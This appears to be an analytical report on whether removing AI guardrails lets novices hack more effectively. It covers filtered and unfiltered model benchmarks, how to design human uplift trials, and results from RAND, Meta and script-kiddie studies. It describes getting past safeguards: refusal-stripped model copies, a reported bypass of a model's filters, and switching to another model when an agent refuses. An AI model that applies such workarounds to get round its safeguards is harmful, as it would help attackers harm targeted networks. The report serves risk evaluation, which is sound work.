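Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, according to Anthropic's system card. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters catch the test prompts, which Opus 4.8 then answers. With r close to 1 and d at zero, the formula reduces to a − b, the full gap between the two models' scores. This is the clearest evidence so far that guardrails can hold back a large amount of ability. Someone who already had Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier restricted model, would gain far less, since Mythos 5 is only modestly better.

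The comparison probably overstates how well the filters work. A benchmark task that asks for an exploit is easy to recognise, whereas a real attacker can disguise the request or split it up. For that attacker, r would be lower and removing the filters would help less. The scores also measure only the model's performance on test tasks, and a novice would still have to put its output to use.

Fable 5's filters also blocked searches for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 allows them, even though Anthropic reports that the new model's cyber performance equals or exceeds that of Mythos 5. Removing the filters now adds little or nothing for that task, since the public can already use the strongest model for it. The filters still block exploit development, and the gap between the unfiltered model and the fallback model is still wide there. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5, which is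 newer than the fallback model, on almost every cyber test that Anthropic reports.

Published scores for closed models often come from a version that most people can't use. In the government tests of Kimi K3, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, according to TechInformed, while the versions on sale have them on. The American models' 20 successes out of 41 on V8 are closer to U than to G.

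### How able open-weight models have become

In 2025, an open-weight model was fairly weak at hacking even with its refusals removed, and much less capable than the best closed models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran several models on two hacking benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 42.2 and 49.5 per cent, about two-thirds of what the company's closed GPT-5 scored. DeepSeek's R1 scored only 26.7 and 16.7 per cent.

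Open-weight models have since become better at hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June, and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation has no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. The 2025 tests were different, so we can't tell how many points open-weight models have gained. But if such a model has refusals at all, removing them now gives an attacker access to a useful ability.

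### When removal makes a difference

The invented figures below change one part of the earlier example at a time.

| Situation | Refusal rate (r) | Success if the model helps (a) | Success with the alternative (b) | Loss from removal (d) | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able model that usually refuses | 90% | 60% | 10% | 2 points | +43 points |
| Able model that seldom refuses | 10% | 60% | 10% | 2 points | +3 points |
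| Model with little ability | 90% | 12% | 10% | 2 points | about 0 |
| Good alternative available | 90% | 60% | 55% | 2 points | +2.5 points |
| Removal damages the model | 90% | 60% | 10% | 40 points | +5 points |

Removing guardrails makes a large difference only if the model can do the task and the guarded version would have refused it. Even then, the gain is smaller if the person can get the same help elsewhere or if the removal makes the model less capable. Exploit writing by Mythos 5 belongs in the top row. In the government tests, the attacks Kimi K3 could carry out belong in the second row, because its safeguards didn't block them. V8 belongs in the third, because Kimi K3 couldn't manage that attack.

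The fourth row also matches a real case. After someone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down a failure of its own filters, but anyone with access to those models can repeat the check. If the company is right, the bypass got round a refusal but gave its user nothing that a weaker model wouldn't have provided.

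## How to measure whether novices gain more than experts

Anthropic can compare Fable with Mythos by running both on the same test tasks. Measuring how much a person gains from either model requires a trial with people, because a novice may ask for the wrong thing or be unable to use a correct answer. The trial has to vary both the model and the user's skill.

### A trial with three arms

The experiment has three groups, or arms, all with internet access. The first has no model, the second has a model with guardrails, and the third has the same model without them. Their success rates are N, G and U, respectively. Each arm includes novices, technical participants and experts, making nine combinations of arm and skill level, or cells.

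Researchers assign people to arms at random within each skill group, so that the arms differ only by chance at the start. But they can't assign skill, and experts may also differ from novices in age, motivation and experience with AI. If experts gain less, their hacking skill may not be the reason. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring skill and experience with AI before assignment and balancing the arms on both.

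The trial also needs a strict definition of a novice. Amazon set a lower and an upper limit on training when it tested whether a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people in the chemical group needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. In a hacking trial, a novice might be someone who knows how to install software but has never taken a security course.

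The two models should differ only in their guardrails. Fable and Mythos would suit the trial because they have the same weights, but outside researchers would need Anthropic to supply them. An open-weight model and a copy with its refusals removed are easier to get, and no developer can update them during the trial, although removing the refusals may have damaged the copy. Participants attack machines that the researchers have built for the trial and cut off from every other network. They use a separate computer to look things up.

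Researchers then score each stage of the attack as well as the whole. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend letting people start every stage even if they failed the one before. In the worked example of the attack chain, the novices' chance of moving through a network described only the few who had got in unaided. Starting everyone inside the network would let researchers measure that chance for all novices. Some participants should still attempt the whole chain, since real attackers have to reach each stage's starting point themselves.

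The best public example to follow for much of this is a biology trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading language models. They registered their main outcome in advance, trained everyone to use models for four hours before assigning them to groups, and blocked AI tools in the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. But the trial had no experts, and its models ran with their safety classifiers off, so it measured something close to U − N for novices only.

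Amazon came closer to comparing guarded and unguarded models. After finding a material gain in planning radiological attacks, it retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the test. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the limits they had set, but they don't report how far its scores fell, so the size of U − G remains unknown.

### The interaction effect

The interaction effect is the novices' gain minus the experts' gain:

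Interaction = (G − N for novices) − (G − N for experts)

A positive value means that the model narrows the gap between novices and experts, and a negative value means that it widens the gap. Replacing G − N with U − G in both brackets shows which group benefits more from removing guardrails. The two interactions can differ in sign.

Here is an invented trial, with technical participants left out to keep it short.

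| Group | Internet only (N) | Guarded model (G) | Unguarded model (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 38% | 44% |
| Experts | 60% | 65% | 68% |

The guarded model adds 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for experts, so novices gain 13 points more than experts (the interaction). Removing the guardrails adds another 6 points for novices and 3 for experts, an interaction of 3 points.

To compare how much novices and experts gain from a model, a study must measure the gain for experts too. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models outscored experts working without AI on three of four sets of biology questions. The experts might have gained just as much from using a model.

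### How many people it takes

Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 participants for RAND's hacking study. A four-cell trial of that size would have about 39 people per cell, few enough that chance can easily move a cell's success rate by several percentage points. The variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of people in the cell. Variances add when one rate is subtracted from another, so a gain includes the error of two cells, and the interaction, which is the difference between the novices' and experts' gains, includes the error of all four.

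The square root of the total variance is the standard error, and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the novices' gain, the standard error is

√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62) / 39] = 0.101

or about 10 points, which gives an interval from −2 to 38. For the interaction of 13 points, the interval runs from −16 to 42. A trial with this result could not tell whether the model narrows the gap between novices and experts, widens it or leaves it alone.

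To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each cell needs about

n = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the cells compared) / δ²

people. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent.

| Quantity | Size | 95% interval with 39 per cell | People needed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
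| Novices' gain from the guarded model | 18 points | −2 to 38 | about 100 |
| Novices' gain minus experts' gain | 13 points | −16 to 42 | about 400 |
| Effect of removal for novices | 6 points | −16 to 28 | about 1,050 |
| Effect of removal for novices minus that for experts | 3 points | −27 to 33 | about 8,000 |

The required sample grows quickly because halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. *Principles and Guidelines* says that, as a rule of thumb, testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect, here the average gain of both groups. The difference between two gains has twice the standard error of their average, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 per cent for new claims about AI, which would raise the required sample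 from 400 to about 680.

The last row would require 16,000 novices and 16,000 experts for the two model arms alone. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to its study and got 527 usable participants. Dividing them among four kinds of weapon and three groups left between 35 and 49 in each cell, close to the size of the invented trial.

Testing only the tasks that the guardrails block would help more than recruiting more people. Suppose the guardrails block one task in five, and removing them adds 30 points for novices and 15 for experts on that task. Averaged over all five tasks, the effects shrink to the 6 and 3 points in the example. If researchers tested only the blocked task, the interaction would be 15 points and they would need at most 350 people per cell. They can find the blocked tasks in advance by running the guarded model on all of them. The result would then apply only to attacks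 that depend on a blocked task.

*Principles and Guidelines* tells researchers to test the interaction itself, because testing the two skill groups separately can wrongly suggest that only novices benefit. With 50 people per cell and the same success rates, the novices' gain from the guarded model would be statistically significant (an interval from about 1 to 35 points) and the experts' gain would not (−14 to 24). The interval for the interaction, which is the difference between those gains, would still run from −13 to 39 and so include zero.

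A nonsignificant result in a small trial isn't evidence that removing guardrails makes no difference. With 39 people per cell, such a result would be compatible with removal raising novices' success rate by 28 percentage points. To claim that removal adds little, researchers need to specify before the trial how large an increase would count as little, and the confidence interval must then lie entirely below that threshold.

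### Getting more from each participant

Scoring each stage gets more information from the same number of participants than counting only those who finish. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without. When the researchers divided the work into steps, people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

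Getting further doesn't guarantee finishing, though. The internet arm did better at only one step, completing a task. Likewise, an intruder who gets through four of five stages may have stolen nothing. Stage scores are good evidence of where a model helps, but researchers need results for the whole chain to estimate how many more attacks would succeed.

Researchers can also give each person several tasks. If ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different tasks, averaging k tasks reduces the variance to

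(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

of its value for a single task. With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.3, it falls to 37 per cent, so the 400 people per cell become about 150 and the 8,000 about 3,000. More tasks have less and less effect, because the variance never drops below ρ times its original value.

Having the same people use both the guarded and unguarded models further reduces the number of participants needed, because a person's general ability affects both results and cancels out in the comparison. If everyone did five tasks with each model, about 1,100 people per skill group could be enough to detect the 3-point interaction. This assumes that removal helps everyone in a skill group equally and that nothing learned with one model carries over to the other. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone who has watched an unguarded model write an exploit may remember how it was done. Researchers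 should at least use different tasks for the two models and randomise the order.

In Amazon's study, one group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the second day of work rather than from the model.

Studies short of human participants could add simulated ones, since a computer can run 8,000 imaginary novices for little money. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) recommend using AI agents alongside human participants, not as replacements. One of the 16 uplift-study researchers they interviewed suggested using agents in pilot runs, where they could reveal a badly built task before any person attempts it. A very large simulation would give a precise estimate of how the simulated novices behave, but if they gave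 up later or asked better questions than real novices, more runs would not correct the error. Simulated experts have already proved unreliable in Murray and colleagues' risk models.

### Differences against ratios

The interaction above is the difference between two gains in percentage points. Comparing ratios instead can reverse the answer, as it did for help with the exploit in the worked example of the attack chain.

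The two measures disagree whenever experts gain more points than novices but gain less relative to their starting success rate. In that example, skilled attackers started with a success rate about 80 times that of novices and gained nearly five times as many points. Disagreement is therefore likely for hard attacks, where novices start close to zero. In the invented trial, experts start only three times as high and gain fewer points, so novices gain more on both measures.

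Ratios also don't show how common success is. Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and a fourfold rise could take people from 1 to 4 per cent or from 20 to 80. Ratios are also very imprecise when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues' 4 completions with models and 5 without give a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. By a rough calculation, the difference is −1 percentage point, with an interval from about −9 to 6. Someone worried about large numbers of new attackers would find the difference more reassuring than the ratio, though even 6 points would matter if many thousands of people tried.

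Researchers should choose between a difference and a ratio before they see the data. Predicting the number of extra attacks requires the difference in success rates, but researchers can easily use a ratio by accident, because logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, reports effects as ratios of odds.

### How trials go wrong

A trial can miss a real difference between groups if its tasks are too hard or too easy. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. With so few successes, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One of their tasks, growing cells, was easier than expected, and 55 per cent of participants who had only the internet managed it. The ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues had a similar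 problem, as most participants without AI managed the task.

Task difficulty can distort results more when researchers compare skill groups. Experts who succeed 95 per cent of the time unaided can gain at most 5 percentage points, so an easy task can make it look as if the model helps novices more. On a very hard task, novices may fail with or without the model while experts improve, so the model appears to widen the gap between them. A success rate near 0 or 100 per cent for any skill group in the internet-only arm is a warning sign. Trials can avoid these distortions by including tasks with a wide range of difficulty and having every skill group attempt all of them.

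Comparing speed only among people who finish can make a helpful model look harmful. For example, 20 of 100 novices might finish a task unaided, in four hours on average. With a model, those 20 might average three hours, and another 18 who would otherwise have failed might average seven. The average time among finishers would then rise from 4 to 4.9 hours, even though the model helped all 38. A large difference in completion rates between people with and without a model suggests this problem. Hong and colleagues avoided it by counting people who hadn't finished as still working, and found that people with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

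Some participants get little from a model because they use it badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices who had help from similar models, so the novices were not getting the best answers available. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image, although much of the work required visual judgment. Training helps, and most of the researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, thought participants should be trained if the test is meant to measure a model's maximum effect. But a trial of trained users estimates what people could do after practice, and may overstate what novices do now. If experts are also better at prompting, a gain that comes from their skill with AI will be mistaken for one that comes from their hacking skill.

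Refusals in an arm that is supposed to have an unguarded model make U look too low. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that safeguards can also produce harmless but unhelpful answers, which are harder to spot. Switching off the filters may leave refusal training in place, so researchers need to search the conversation records for both refusals and unhelpful answers. They also need to record which model answered, in case a filter passed the request to an older model. Participants' impressions are a poor substitute for these checks. Nearly 90 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards, but a novice may not notice that an answer leaves something out.

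Guardrails can also change during a trial. A researcher preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If refusals rise partway through a trial, people who start late receive a different treatment from those who start early. Fixing the version prevents this, but the model will be old by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues, for example, finished in August 2025 and published in February 2026. RAND's follow-up, by Sperisen and colleagues, found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive abilities much more widely available than the 2025 models in the company's trial had. A trial can still show how skill affects the use of a given model, but its success rates soon underestimate what current models allow.

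Finally, most practice targets have no defenders. The cybersecurity researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called task realism a big challenge, since uplift on an unrealistic task is weak evidence about real attacks. Without defenders, a novice who tries hundreds of noisy commands until one works scores as well as an expert who gets in unnoticed. That makes novices look more capable than they are, and it may exaggerate their gain if the model encourages such trial and error. Researchers can check by installing ordinary monitoring software on the targets and counting how many successful attacks would have set off an alarm before they finished. An attack that triggers an alarm might still succeed if nobody responds in time, so people should monitor at least some of the targets.

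## Trials of people using AI assistants for hacking tasks

Most of the evidence on how well people hack with an AI assistant comes from three studies. The studies recruited different kinds of people, and one used a model without its usual safeguards, so the results don't all measure the same gain.

The largest trial is the RAND study by Aguirre and colleagues, which AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and technical participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges included three complete attack chains. Only half the participants, chosen at random, could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

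Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, according to Sperisen and colleagues. A chatbot only gives advice, so participants had to run each command themselves, work out whether it had succeeded, and describe any error well enough to get useful help.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift* (2026), Che, Poveda and colleagues focused on the least skilled attackers, known as script kiddies. They designed eight tasks that such an attacker might realistically attempt with few resources. The tasks covered five categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and experts checked that each step was feasible. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some using only the internet and others using code written by mid-2025 language models.

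The oldest of the three trials, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), tested whether Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B helped 62 of the company's employees attack practice machines. Half of them were offensive security experts. Each person spent an hour attacking one machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with the model as well. Each attack had four phases: finding out what was running on the machine, identifying a weakness, breaking in, and gaining full control. Meta called the 31 non-experts novices, but they had to be familiar with the Linux command line to take part, so they count as technical participants here.

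| Study | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | A separate group | Guarded chatbots of 2025 | G − N |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Internet only | Code written by models of mid-2025 | G − N |
| Wan and colleagues | 31 technical participants and 31 experts | First hour, search engine only | Second hour, "unmoderated" Llama 3 405B | U − N |

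"Unmoderated" probably means that Meta put no filter on the model. The model may still have had refusal training, since Wan and colleagues use a different term, "helpful-only", for the version in their phishing test.

### How much further people got

In the RAND trial, AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack chain. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains with or without AI.

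Although the results on the harder chains were not significant, they limit how much AI could have helped. About 78 people had AI. If all of them attempted a chain and none completed it, the true completion rate for similar people is probably below 4 per cent, so AI probably raised it by no more than about 4 points. A few successes would raise that limit only slightly. This suggests that nearly everyone below expert level would have needed more than a working day to carry out the harder attacks with the chatbots of 2025. AI might still have tripled a very small chance of success without the trial detecting it.

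Che and colleagues counted steps instead of completed attacks, and found a significant gain. Novices with model-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than the internet-only group, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 1.71. They completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and either group was equally likely to do better on each task, seven or more of the eight would favour the code group only about 3.5 per cent of the time.

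The researchers' meta-analysis of the same attempts, which treated each task as a small study and pooled the results, was less clear. It gave a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen attempt with code would get further than one without, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent, so the result was not significant. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were too few, which is plausible with only about 13 attempts at each.

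Both estimates are positive, so they don't contradict each other, but the evidence that the code helped is much better than the evidence on how much it helped. A gain of 0.16 steps would hardly matter, while a gain of 1.71 steps could be most of a short attack.

Meta's participants gained less, if they gained anything. The non-experts completed 39 phases with Llama and 32 without it, out of a possible 124 each time. That is 22 per cent more, but only about one extra phase for every four or five people. If the model had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about a third of the time (p = 0.34). None of the non-experts gained full control of a machine in either hour, even though users of Hack The Box, the training site that hosted the exercise, mostly rate both machines as easy. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model than without it (p = 0.75).

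The non-experts rated the model more highly than their results justified. Of the 31, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with it, and as a group they reported significantly less mental effort. But across all participants, these ratings correlated only very weakly (below 0.2) with how much faster people worked. A novice's belief that AI has made them a capable hacker is therefore poor evidence that it has.

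Llama 3 405B is more than two years old and far behind current models, so Meta's result is mainly of historical interest. The models in the other two studies were much better, but the gains were still modest. The kind of task may partly explain this. In biology, Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain in accuracy on written questions, while novices in a laboratory gained much less from similar models. Hacking a practice machine is more like the laboratory work, because a person can know what to do and still fail to do it.

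### Where in the attack AI helped

AI helped novices in the RAND trial most on the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task.

If AI teaches novices the basics, more of them reach the later stages. If it mainly keeps people from giving up, it may raise the number of serious attempts even when each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Their trial could easily have underestimated the effect of motivation, because participants had agreed to spend hours on the challenges, while someone at home can quit after the first error message.

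The non-experts in Meta's trial also seemed to do better with the model at an early phase, identifying a weakness in the target, but that difference was not significant either. None of them completed the last phase, so there was no improvement there.

A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), followed one computer science student for almost a year as she attempted hacking challenges with an AI agent. It concluded that the agent made it easier to start by giving her an overview, structure and guidance. The student co-wrote the paper and had about six years' experience of running computer systems, so her case is weak evidence about people with no technical background. The study compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried the same competition challenges, but rightly ran no statistical tests on a sample of one.

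Help with the early stages of an attack can still matter a great deal if the later stages are easy or someone else will do them. For example, a novice who gets a working login could sell it to a criminal group. None of the three studies tested this, and access to their practice machines had no resale value.

### Whether novices gained more than others

All three studies contain some sign of skill-levelling. In each case there is another plausible explanation.

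Novices gained 18 points from AI on the easiest chain and technical participants gained 5, a difference that Aguirre and colleagues say "may be indicative" of skill-levelling. But a trial of 157 people is too small to establish a 13-point difference. Even if nobody had succeeded without AI, which would make the margin of error as small as possible, a simple comparison would give a 95 per cent interval that includes zero. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve, since the easiest chain is the one they were most likely to complete unaided.

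Among participants who completed a challenge in the RAND trial, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. Leaving out people who didn't finish, including anyone who needed more than the eight hours allowed, could well have made AI look less useful than it was, particularly for novices.

Meta's results seem to show a stronger contrast, with non-experts completing 22 per cent more phases with the model and experts 6 per cent fewer. Wan and colleagues randomised which machine people attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines should not have biased the result. But they always gave people the model in the second hour instead of randomising that too.

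By the second hour, participants had already spent an hour practising with the same tools. Tiredness, or meetings they had to get to when a session ran late, might have slowed them down. These effects of the order probably don't cancel out when comparing the gains of non-experts and experts, because an hour's practice should help someone who has never attacked a machine far more than it helps a professional. Meta could therefore have seen the gap between the two groups appear to narrow even if the model was no use at all.

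The researchers could have estimated the effect of practice by giving half of each group the model in the first hour. The break between the two hours also varied, because an outage forced seven of the 31 experts to do their second hour on a later day.

Che and colleagues conclude that model-written code benefited weaker performers disproportionately. Among novices who completed tasks both with and without it, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers.

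Some of this narrowing may be regression to the mean. On a noisy test, some people score low because they had a bad day, and they tend to do better next time without any help. If people's results on two sets of tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the group that did worse on the first set will on average be only half as far behind on the second. The novices made fewer than three attempts each on average, so a correlation that low is quite possible. A group that did both sets of tasks without code would show how much of the gap closes by itself.

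Everyone in that comparison was also a novice, so even if the weaker novices caught up with the stronger ones, that wouldn't show that novices are catching up with professionals. Only Meta tested experts, and the model they used was too weak to help them.

Hacking competitions have also given mixed results. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that AI gave lower-ranked teams the largest advantage, whereas *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that novices wrote worse prompts, which led to errors and failed tasks. Based on the trials alone, AI more likely than not narrows the skill gap on easy tasks, where novices have the most to learn and skilled people can already do the work. There is almost no evidence about hard attacks, because so few people completed any.

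### What refusals did in the RAND trial

Half of the participants who had AI met at least one refusal. Of those, 40 per cent (about 16 people, or a fifth of the AI group) needed three or more follow-up questions. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that guardrails made participants less efficient.

The need for follow-ups suggests that many refusals delayed people without stopping them. With eight hours available, a participant might lose 20 minutes to a refusal and still finish an easy challenge, but the same delay could keep them from completing the last step of a hard one. If guardrails mainly caused delay, removing them would have improved speed more than completion.

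This trial cannot show how much removing the guardrails would have helped, because it compared people with AI to people without it. It measured G − N and had no group from which to estimate U. Comparing the people who met refusals with those who didn't would not provide that estimate, because refusals were not assigned at random. Someone stuck on installing a tool asks harmless questions, while someone close to breaking in asks for help with the break-in and is more likely to get a refusal. The people who met refusals could therefore have better results than the rest even if the refusals did not help them.

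If a guarded model produces only a small average gain, it may have been unable to do the task or may have refused to. Removing the guardrails might add much only if the model refused.

Lack of ability seems to explain the failures on the harder RAND chains better than refusals do. Nearly everyone failed, including nearly all of the people who never met a refusal, though some of them may not have got far enough to ask for anything a model would decline. When Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to newer public models working as agents, the agents solved them all. That test changed both the model and the way it was used, but it did not use a version with the guardrails removed.

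Removing guardrails may have little effect on the easier parts of an attack. Wan and colleagues found that Llama 3 and comparable models complied more often with requests about early tasks, such as network reconnaissance, than with requests about more dangerous ones, such as gaining higher privileges. If the RAND models behaved the same way, novices gained most at the steps where guardrails blocked the least. Removing the guardrails would then help mainly with later steps, which few participants reached.

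An unguarded model might also add very little help with the simple attacks in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, since Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused to help when given the work one step at a time. But the researchers had already divided the tasks into steps and had experts check them, and a novice working alone would not have that preparation.

Meta's experiment, despite its weaknesses, gives more direct evidence about removing guardrails. If people do at least as well with a guarded model as with no model, removing its guardrails can't add more than the unguarded model's total gain, U − N. Meta found a total gain of about 0.23 phases per non-expert, with a wide margin of error. Taken at face value, that is the most that removing Llama 3's guardrails could have added, and it is small because even the unguarded model wasn't much use. A finding of little benefit limits the effect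 of removal only if the model tested was unguarded. This limit comes from a 2024 model and doesn't apply to the stronger models of 2026.

In another part of the same paper, Wan and colleagues used a set of written prompts to test Llama Guard 3, a filter that checks both requests and answers. The filter cut the rate at which Llama 3 405B complied with requests for help with cyberattacks by 50.4 per cent, but wrongly blocked about 10 per cent of borderline but acceptable requests. Meta would have had an estimate of U − G from people if a third group of employees had attacked the machines with the filter switched on.

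Subtracting RAND's result (G − N) from Meta's (roughly U − N) would give the effect of removing guardrails only if both studies used the same model, tasks and kind of participant. Meta's unguarded model was a year older and much weaker than RAND's guarded ones, so the subtraction could easily make guardrails appear to increase attackers' success.

Outside cybersecurity, Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 Anthropic study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that had three arms and used both the ordinary Claude 3 and a helpful-only version. It found no significant uplift. It had only 30 participants, or about ten per arm if the arms were equal. With success rates near 50 per cent, the difference between two arms of that size has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a very large effect from removing guardrails. All 30 participants were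 experts, so the trial could not have measured the effect on novices.

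## AI agents that carry out the attack themselves

Participants in RAND's trial had to turn a chatbot's advice into working commands. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the output, and changes its approach when something fails. It continues until it reaches the goal or its budget runs out. The person using it doesn't have to learn how to carry out the attack.

An AI agent can take over several tasks that require skill: deciding what to try, writing or adapting code, operating tools, and working out why they failed. The person still has to choose a victim, state a goal, install the agent, pay for it, and restart it when it hangs. They also have to judge whether the result is worth anything and, if they want money, find a way to get paid. Some of this takes good judgement, but most of it takes little knowledge of computer security.

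### The RAND challenges, repeated with agents

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's earlier trial to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a Claude model run commands on the user's computer. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and model use for the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers wrote prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity and did little else except step in when a process hung.

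No novices took part in the retest. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, whereas a beginner might stop a run too early or believe an agent that wrongly reports success. But a beginner could have written the same prompts. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to install and run, but point out that a chatbot can help them.

The barrier fell on these tasks because the models were better, because they carried out the tasks instead of giving advice, or both. Removing guardrails did not lower it, since Claude Code was a public product with guardrails. The agent solved every challenge with those guardrails in place, so removing them could only save time. Solving each challenge once doesn't prove that the agent would always succeed, but at these prices a novice can run it again.

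Many live systems may be no harder to attack than the ones in these exercises. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. When attackers recently used agents against British organisations, the weaknesses they exploited were not new either, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

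Guardrails may still matter more on live targets, because hacking exercises are an ordinary part of security training and a model has less reason to refuse them than a request to break into a named company. Some developers have also tightened their guardrails since RAND's retest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The American consulting firm Booz Allen (2026), which ranks models by hacking ability, found in October that every leading US provider it tested restricted attacks by agents. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks because the firm had no specially authorised account with their providers. If RAND's retest were repeated with the products of late 2026, G might be lower, so removing the guardrails might add more.

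Agents also give guardrails more chances to stop an attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack takes 200 steps and a filter has an independent 1 per cent chance of stopping each one. Only about 13 per cent of attacks would get through. But a novice whose agent refuses halfway could hand the rest of the job to another model. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on the progress a different model had made on a target, which saved time and money.

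### Longer attacks with the safeguards off

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a security expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The measure shows roughly how much expert labour a novice can replace with a single instruction.

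The test is too easy to measure the limits of the newest models. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, even though AISI had capped the amount of text it could process. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI can't tell how quickly the model's reliability would fall on longer ones. Experts have timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

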